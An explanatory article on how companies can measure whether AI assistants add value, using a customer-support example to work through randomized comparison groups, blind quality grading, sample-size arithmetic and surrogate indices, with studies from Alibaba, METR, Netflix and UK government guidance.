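The company first has to say what result it wants. Saving time is not enough unless the company knows what it will do with the time. In this case, it wants to solve more problems permanently without spending more on each one. It picks one measure each for speed, quality, later results and cost, and sets the targets before anyone gets the assistant.

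| | Measure | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Staff minutes per contact, including colleagues' corrections | At least 5% lower |
| Quality | Share of sampled replies that meet the company's own standard, now 90% | No more than 5 points lower |
| Downstream outcome | Share of customers who return with the same problem within 14 days | Down from 20% to 19% |
| Full cost | Licences, tokens, training, checking and staff time per solved problem | No higher |

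The measures check one another. An agent who ends chats early improves the first but probably worsens the third.

Setting targets early also stops managers from searching the results for a favorable one. Four measures across five groups of agents make 20 comparisons. If the assistant had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 64% chance that at least one looked statistically significant at the 5% level. The UK government's evaluation manual, the Magenta Book, now recommends registering evaluation plans in advance, according to Civil Service World's *Treasury publishes ‘significantly revised’ Magenta Book*.

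McKinsey also tells companies to define value first and to stop funding projects that miss agreed targets at fixed checkpoints. But its first checkpoint, at the end of a pilot, is based on technical performance and early adoption, so a tool can pass it without evidence that it helps customers. McKinsey sells advice on AI programmes, and its article gives no results from companies that followed the method.

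### Keeping a comparison group

The company can choose 120 agents at random to get the assistant and leave another 120 without it. If it has already decided to introduce the assistant everywhere, it can still randomize who gets it first. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, recommends considering both methods, since access to software is easy to control.

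A small team can instead alternate between working with and without AI. In one of the guidance's hypothetical examples, 12 officers assess grant applications for 20 working days, and each day half of them, chosen at random, use AI. That gives 120 officer-days with AI and 120 without (the figure in the guidance is 60 of each, apparently by mistake). Constant switching may confuse people, and this design can't show how they would work after months with the tool.

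The comparison has to last long enough for failures to appear, and past records can show how long that takes. If 60% of repeat contacts arrive within three days and 95% within 14 days, a three-day window misses 40% of them.

Some failures never appear in the records. In the same grant example, officers with AI reject 10% of applications and the others reject 5%, while successful appeals are equally common in both groups. According to the guidance, this suggests that the additional rejections were correct. But wrongly rejected applicants may give up instead of appealing. Fully checking a random sample of rejected applications would provide better evidence.

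After everyone has the tool, a company can still follow customers from the trial, but it can no longer measure how the tool's effect on employees develops. Alibaba gave its assistant to all support agents the day after its four-week experiment ended, although Ni and colleagues found that agents were still using it more from week to week. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether the harm to the top-rated agents faded as they got used to the assistant. Keeping even a few hundred agents without it for another two months might have shown whether it did.

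### Grading the work blind

Time savings mean little if the work has also changed. Some developers in METR's second experiment said the quality of their code, or the amount of testing and documentation, depended on whether they were allowed to use AI.

To compare quality, the company draws random replies from both groups, removes names and any trace of the tool, and shuffles the replies. Experienced reviewers then grade them against a written standard. The sample should include conversations that an agent abandoned or passed to a colleague, because otherwise the worst results drop out. Two reviewers should grade some of the same replies, since frequent disagreement means the standard is too vague. The company can also ask reviewers which replies they think AI drafted. If they are usually right, the grading wasn't blind.

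The UK guidance describes such a procedure for civil servants who write briefing notes for ministers. A supervisor and an independent expert score a random selection of notes. The supervisor may know who used AI, but the expert is not told. In the guidance's hypothetical results, notes written with AI take 3 hours 15 minutes and score 80% on average, while notes written without it take 4 hours 55 minutes and score 81%. The guidance concludes that AI saved time without reducing quality.

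That conclusion depends on how many notes the experts read. If scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and the experts grade 100 notes from each group, then by the rule of thumb from the first section, the trial can reliably detect only differences of six points or more. A real loss of three points could easily go unnoticed. People in both groups in the example wrote about five notes each, so those with AI gained more than eight hours over the test period but did not produce more notes. An evaluator would still have to find out how they used those hours.

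The support company has the same difficulty. If 90% of replies currently pass, grading 100 from each group reliably detects only a fall of 12 points or more. Detecting a fall of five points requires grading 576 from each group, which takes 96 hours in total at five minutes a reply. That is a reasonable amount of time for a decision about 240 people's work, but it covers far more replies than the handful a manager might look at.

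### Why value takes more data than activity

Later results need larger samples still. The rule of thumb again puts the number of observations per group at about 16σ²/δ². Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, call it widely adopted in both academia and industry. For a yes-or-no outcome, σ² is p(1 − p), where p is the share of cases in which the answer is yes. To detect a fall in repeat contacts from 20% to 19%, the company needs

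16 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.01² = 25,600 contacts per group.

In the first section's example, detecting a 10% cut in handle time took 1,600 tickets per group. Detecting a 10% cut in repeat contacts, from 20% to 18%, would take 6,400. A drafting tool will probably change repeat contacts by a smaller percentage than drafting time, because many other things affect whether a problem stays solved. A smaller change would require an even larger sample, since halving the effect quadruples the number of tickets needed.

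The figure of 25,600 also assumes that contacts are independent of one another. In fact, some agents solve more problems than others, so 500 contacts with one agent contain less information than one contact with each of 500 agents. If each agent handles m contacts, the company has to multiply the sample by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ (rho) is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from lasting differences between agents. The table assumes that ρ is only 1%.

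| Contacts per agent during the trial | Contacts needed per group | Agents needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 89,000 | 358 |
| 500 | 153,000 | 307 |
| 1,000 | 281,000 | 282 |
| 2,000 | 537,000 | 269 |

Running the trial for longer hardly helps, because the company keeps learning about the same agents. However long the trial runs, the company needs at least 256 agents in each group, and it has 120. Websites have a similar problem when the same users return many times. Zhou and colleagues at Apple describe an experiment that should have taken one week by the standard formula but needed four once they allowed for repeated visits.

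A company can run the trial with fewer agents if it has records from before the tool arrived. It can then use difference-in-differences, which compares changes in agents' repeat-contact rates and so removes lasting differences between agents. If those differences are perfectly stable and each agent handles 500 contacts in the month before and 500 in the month after, the number of agents needed per group falls from 307 to 102. Real agents' rates drift, so the reduction will be smaller, but it may still make the trial feasible.

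Effects by skill group are harder to measure. If the company splits its agents into a stronger and a weaker half, detecting a one-point difference between the effects in the two halves takes four times as many agents as detecting a one-point effect overall. Alibaba could divide its agents into fifths because it had 5,940 of them and about 2.56 million chats. The support company should probably use only two groups, based on agents' results before the trial, and treat any difference as a reason to investigate further.

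A manager with 40 agents has no good way to measure a one-point change in the repeat-contact rate. A trial with 20 agents in each group and a month of earlier records can reliably detect only a change of about 2.3 points, which is more than a tenth of all repeat contacts. Changes in handle time are clear within days, so managers tend to base their decision on them even when everyone agrees that solving problems is more important. An inconclusive result on repeat contacts can make this worse, because managers may read it as proof that quality held up. It would be better to report the range of effects consistent with the data.

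### When an early measure can stand in for a later one

A company can sometimes predict a later result from early measures. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) explains when this works. The method combines an experiment that measured only an AI tool's effect on early results with past records that contain both the early results and the later one. Researchers use the records to predict the later result for each combination of early results, and this prediction is the surrogate index. The tool's effect on the index is then an estimate of its effect on the later result.

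In the simplest version, the company multiplies the effect on each early measure by that measure's weight in the records and adds up the products. Suppose past records show that a repeat contact goes with a 6-point lower chance that the customer renews a contract, and each additional star in the customer's rating with a 2-point higher chance. If the assistant cuts repeat contacts by 1 percentage point and raises ratings by 0.04 stars, the predicted effect on renewals is

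0.01 × 6 + 0.04 × 2 = 0.14 points.

If 80% of customers renew, measuring a change that small directly would require tracking about 1.3 million customers per group until their contracts expire.

The prediction is right only under three conditions. The first is that access to the tool was random, or equivalent to random. The second, surrogacy, is that the tool affects the later result only through the early measures, so once we know those measures, knowing who had the tool doesn't help us predict renewals any better. Surrogacy also requires that no hidden cause affects both the early measures and the later result. The third, comparability, is that the early measures and the later result are related in the same way in the experiment as in the old records.

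Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job training programme in California that had tracked participants for nine years. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them using records from three other sites. Employment, earnings and benefit data from the first six quarters produced an estimate close to the programme's actual long-term effect on employment, with a standard error 35% smaller than that of a direct measurement. The error is smaller because the index excludes variation in later employment that is unrelated to the early results. The test shows only that six quarters are enough for that programme. The researchers propose building a library of such tests for other kinds of programme.

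Customer ratings at Alibaba show how surrogacy can fail with AI. Suppose the company had used ratings to predict repeat contacts, and that in its old records each additional star went with 5 points fewer repeat contacts. Among the lowest-rated fifth of agents, access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.81 stars, which predicts a fall of about 4 points. Repeat contacts did not change. Luck in the ranking of agents may have exaggerated the gain in ratings, but even half of it would predict a 2-point fall. (The average gain of 0.04 stars is less informative, because it predicts a fall too small for the experiment to detect.)

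In the old records, better ratings go with fewer repeat contacts because solving a customer's problem leads to both. Those records would be misleading here because a better rating does not itself prevent a repeat contact, and the assistant seems to have raised ratings by making conversations quicker and easier. More than half of the 0.14-point prediction for renewals comes from ratings, so the company should be cautious about that figure too, unless easier conversations themselves make customers more loyal.

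Using several early measures often helps predict later results. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertisement that tricks people into clicking. Clicks alone would predict more purchases, but the time people spend on the website would probably show that they weren't interested.

### How well early results predict later ones

Technology companies have the most experience with such predictions. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examined 1,098 versions of features that Netflix had tested. It used the first 14 days of data on a metric to predict its value at 63 days. The statistical conclusions from these predictions were about 95% consistent with those from the actual 63-day results.

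That agreement rate makes the index look more useful than it is to a company looking for improvements. Of the versions that the 63-day results showed were worth launching, the index identified 79% in one comparison and 65% in another. The index can have a high agreement rate and still miss this many good versions if most versions make little difference. For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 versions are worth launching, and the index misses 30 of them and wrongly approves 20 others. It then agrees with the long-term result 95% of the time but misses 30% of the versions worth launching.

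*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Participants agreed that effects seldom switch between good and bad over time. They also found it hard to predict the later value of the metric they cared about more accurately than by simply using its early value. But the size of an effect can change a lot. At Pinterest, a notification badge first raised the number of daily users by 7%, and the gain later shrank to 2.5%.

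The exceptions, where early results later reversed, are more relevant to AI-assisted work because they were more common when a company changed the quality of what it offered. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above the comparison group's after three months. Facebook found that sending only relevant notifications reduced the time people spent on the site at first but increased it after a year. AI often changes quality and volume together, so a company that trades some quality for more output could see the opposite, an early gain followed by a loss. These are consumer websites, though, and nobody has collected similar evidence for office work.

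Choosing a policy by its short-term revenue can also fail. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that a surrogate index based on more than a month of data gave the same estimated effects as actual revenue over 18 months. But a policy designed to maximize revenue over the first one to six months did not do detectably better than existing practice.

### Checking a proxy after it becomes a target

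Goodhart's law applies to these predictions too. One workshop participant gave the example of a platform where activity after seven days predicts activity after 60 days. A team can raise the seven-day figure by sending users a notification every seven days, without making them any more attached to the platform.

Suppose the support company starts paying a bonus for few repeat contacts within 14 days. Agents can earn it by solving problems, by recording a second contact as a new problem, or by telling customers to allow three weeks for a refund. To check which is happening, the company can randomly choose which teams get the bonus and give the others the same average pay without it. Staff outside those teams then call a random sample of customers whose problems are marked as solved. If the bonus teams have fewer repeat contacts but the calls don't find a higher share of problems solved there,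 the drop in repeat contacts is not evidence of better support. The calls should not affect anyone's pay, or agents will have a reason to manipulate those results too.

Sigerson and colleagues conclude that validating an index requires at least some long experiments. They warn that companies usually stop a trial early when the results look terrible, so the trials that run long enough to check an index's predictions mostly involve changes that looked promising. An index can therefore have a good record and still be untested on harmful changes.

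An index also needs to be checked again for each new kind of tool. Participants generally agreed that an index works only for experiments similar to the ones it came from. Alibaba's assistant raised ratings and its AI agent lowered them, but neither changed repeat contacts, so a formula fitted to the assistant would have been a poor guide to the agent.

The uncertainty reported with a surrogate index estimate is also usually too small, because it covers ordinary variation in the data but not the chance that surrogacy or comparability fails. If either fails, a predicted gain of 0.14 points with a narrow range around it may be a precise estimate of something other than the long-term gain.

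### When a clean comparison is impossible

METR had trouble finding developers who would do half their work without AI. It is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and experiments in which everyone gets the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. This would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part, and the estimates would be less precise.

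An employer can withhold AI licences from a control group, but those employees may then use a chatbot on their own phones. It is often easier to leave everyone's tools alone and randomly assign something extra, such as training, a new feature or a larger token budget. However, this makes the difference between the groups smaller. If using AI raises accepted output by 10%, and training raises the share of employees who use it from 60% to 75%, average output rises by only 1.5%. Detecting that takes about 44 times as many people as comparing full use with none. The trial also measures the value of the training rather than of the tool, though a company deciding whether to pay for more training would want that figure.

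If agents with the assistant pass its answers to colleagues without it, the trial can understate the tool's effect, so the company should randomize whole teams rather than individuals. This spillover was less of a concern at Alibaba, because agents worked independently and 84% of the official agents worked from home. Spillovers can also make a tool look too good, as when salespeople with AI win customers from colleagues without it and the trial shows a gain although the company sells no more in total. In that case, the company should compare whole sales regions. Both approaches reduce the effective sample size, since members of a team or region tend to have similar results.

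Suppliers often update AI tools during a trial. A company can ask for a fixed version, but that version may be out of date by the time the results arrive. It can instead let the tool change and measure the effect of having the current version. Sigerson and colleagues point out that such a trial measures a sequence of changes, so it can't show what any one of them contributed. The UK guidance recommends recording which model was in use and repeating the evaluation at regular intervals. A small comparison group kept for years would support these repeat evaluations, provided its members take turns going without the tool.

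Comparing individuals doesn't work when a company redesigns a whole process, because one claims handler can't follow the new process while the next desk follows the old one. The company can instead introduce the new process at randomly chosen sites first, but most companies have few sites. If three of six sites are redesigned, there is a 10% chance that they will be either the three best or the three worst even if the redesign does nothing. This test therefore can't produce a result that is significant at the usual 5% level with only six sites. With eight sites, four of them redesigned, the chance falls to about 3%.

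If there is only one site, the company can still collect evidence on each step by which the tool should have helped. The UK guidance describes this for an AI chatbot introduced during an overhaul of a government website. Evaluators track user satisfaction and calls to the help centre. They also look for signs that the chatbot's answers were more accurate than the old chatbot's, and for other changes that could explain the results. Such an analysis can strengthen or weaken the case that the chatbot helped, but it can't measure how much.

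The last resort is to ask people. After its 2026 survey of technical workers, METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, for example by asking how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI. It also suggests asking managers or productivity researchers instead of the workers themselves. METR expects managers and researchers to give less biased answers but hasn't tested this, and finance executives' direct estimates of AI's effect were three times what their own revenue and staffing figures implied.

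Asking people to give something up might make their answers more realistic. The median respondent to METR's survey said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep their AI tools for that month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because the employer gets most of the benefit of an employee's work. It suggests that a future survey take away some respondents' access and ask employers how much money they would accept to lose the tools. A company could do something similar by letting each department choose between its AI licences and a sum of money to spend on something else. Managers would then have a reason to find out what the licences are worth, since keeping them might mean not hiring someone.
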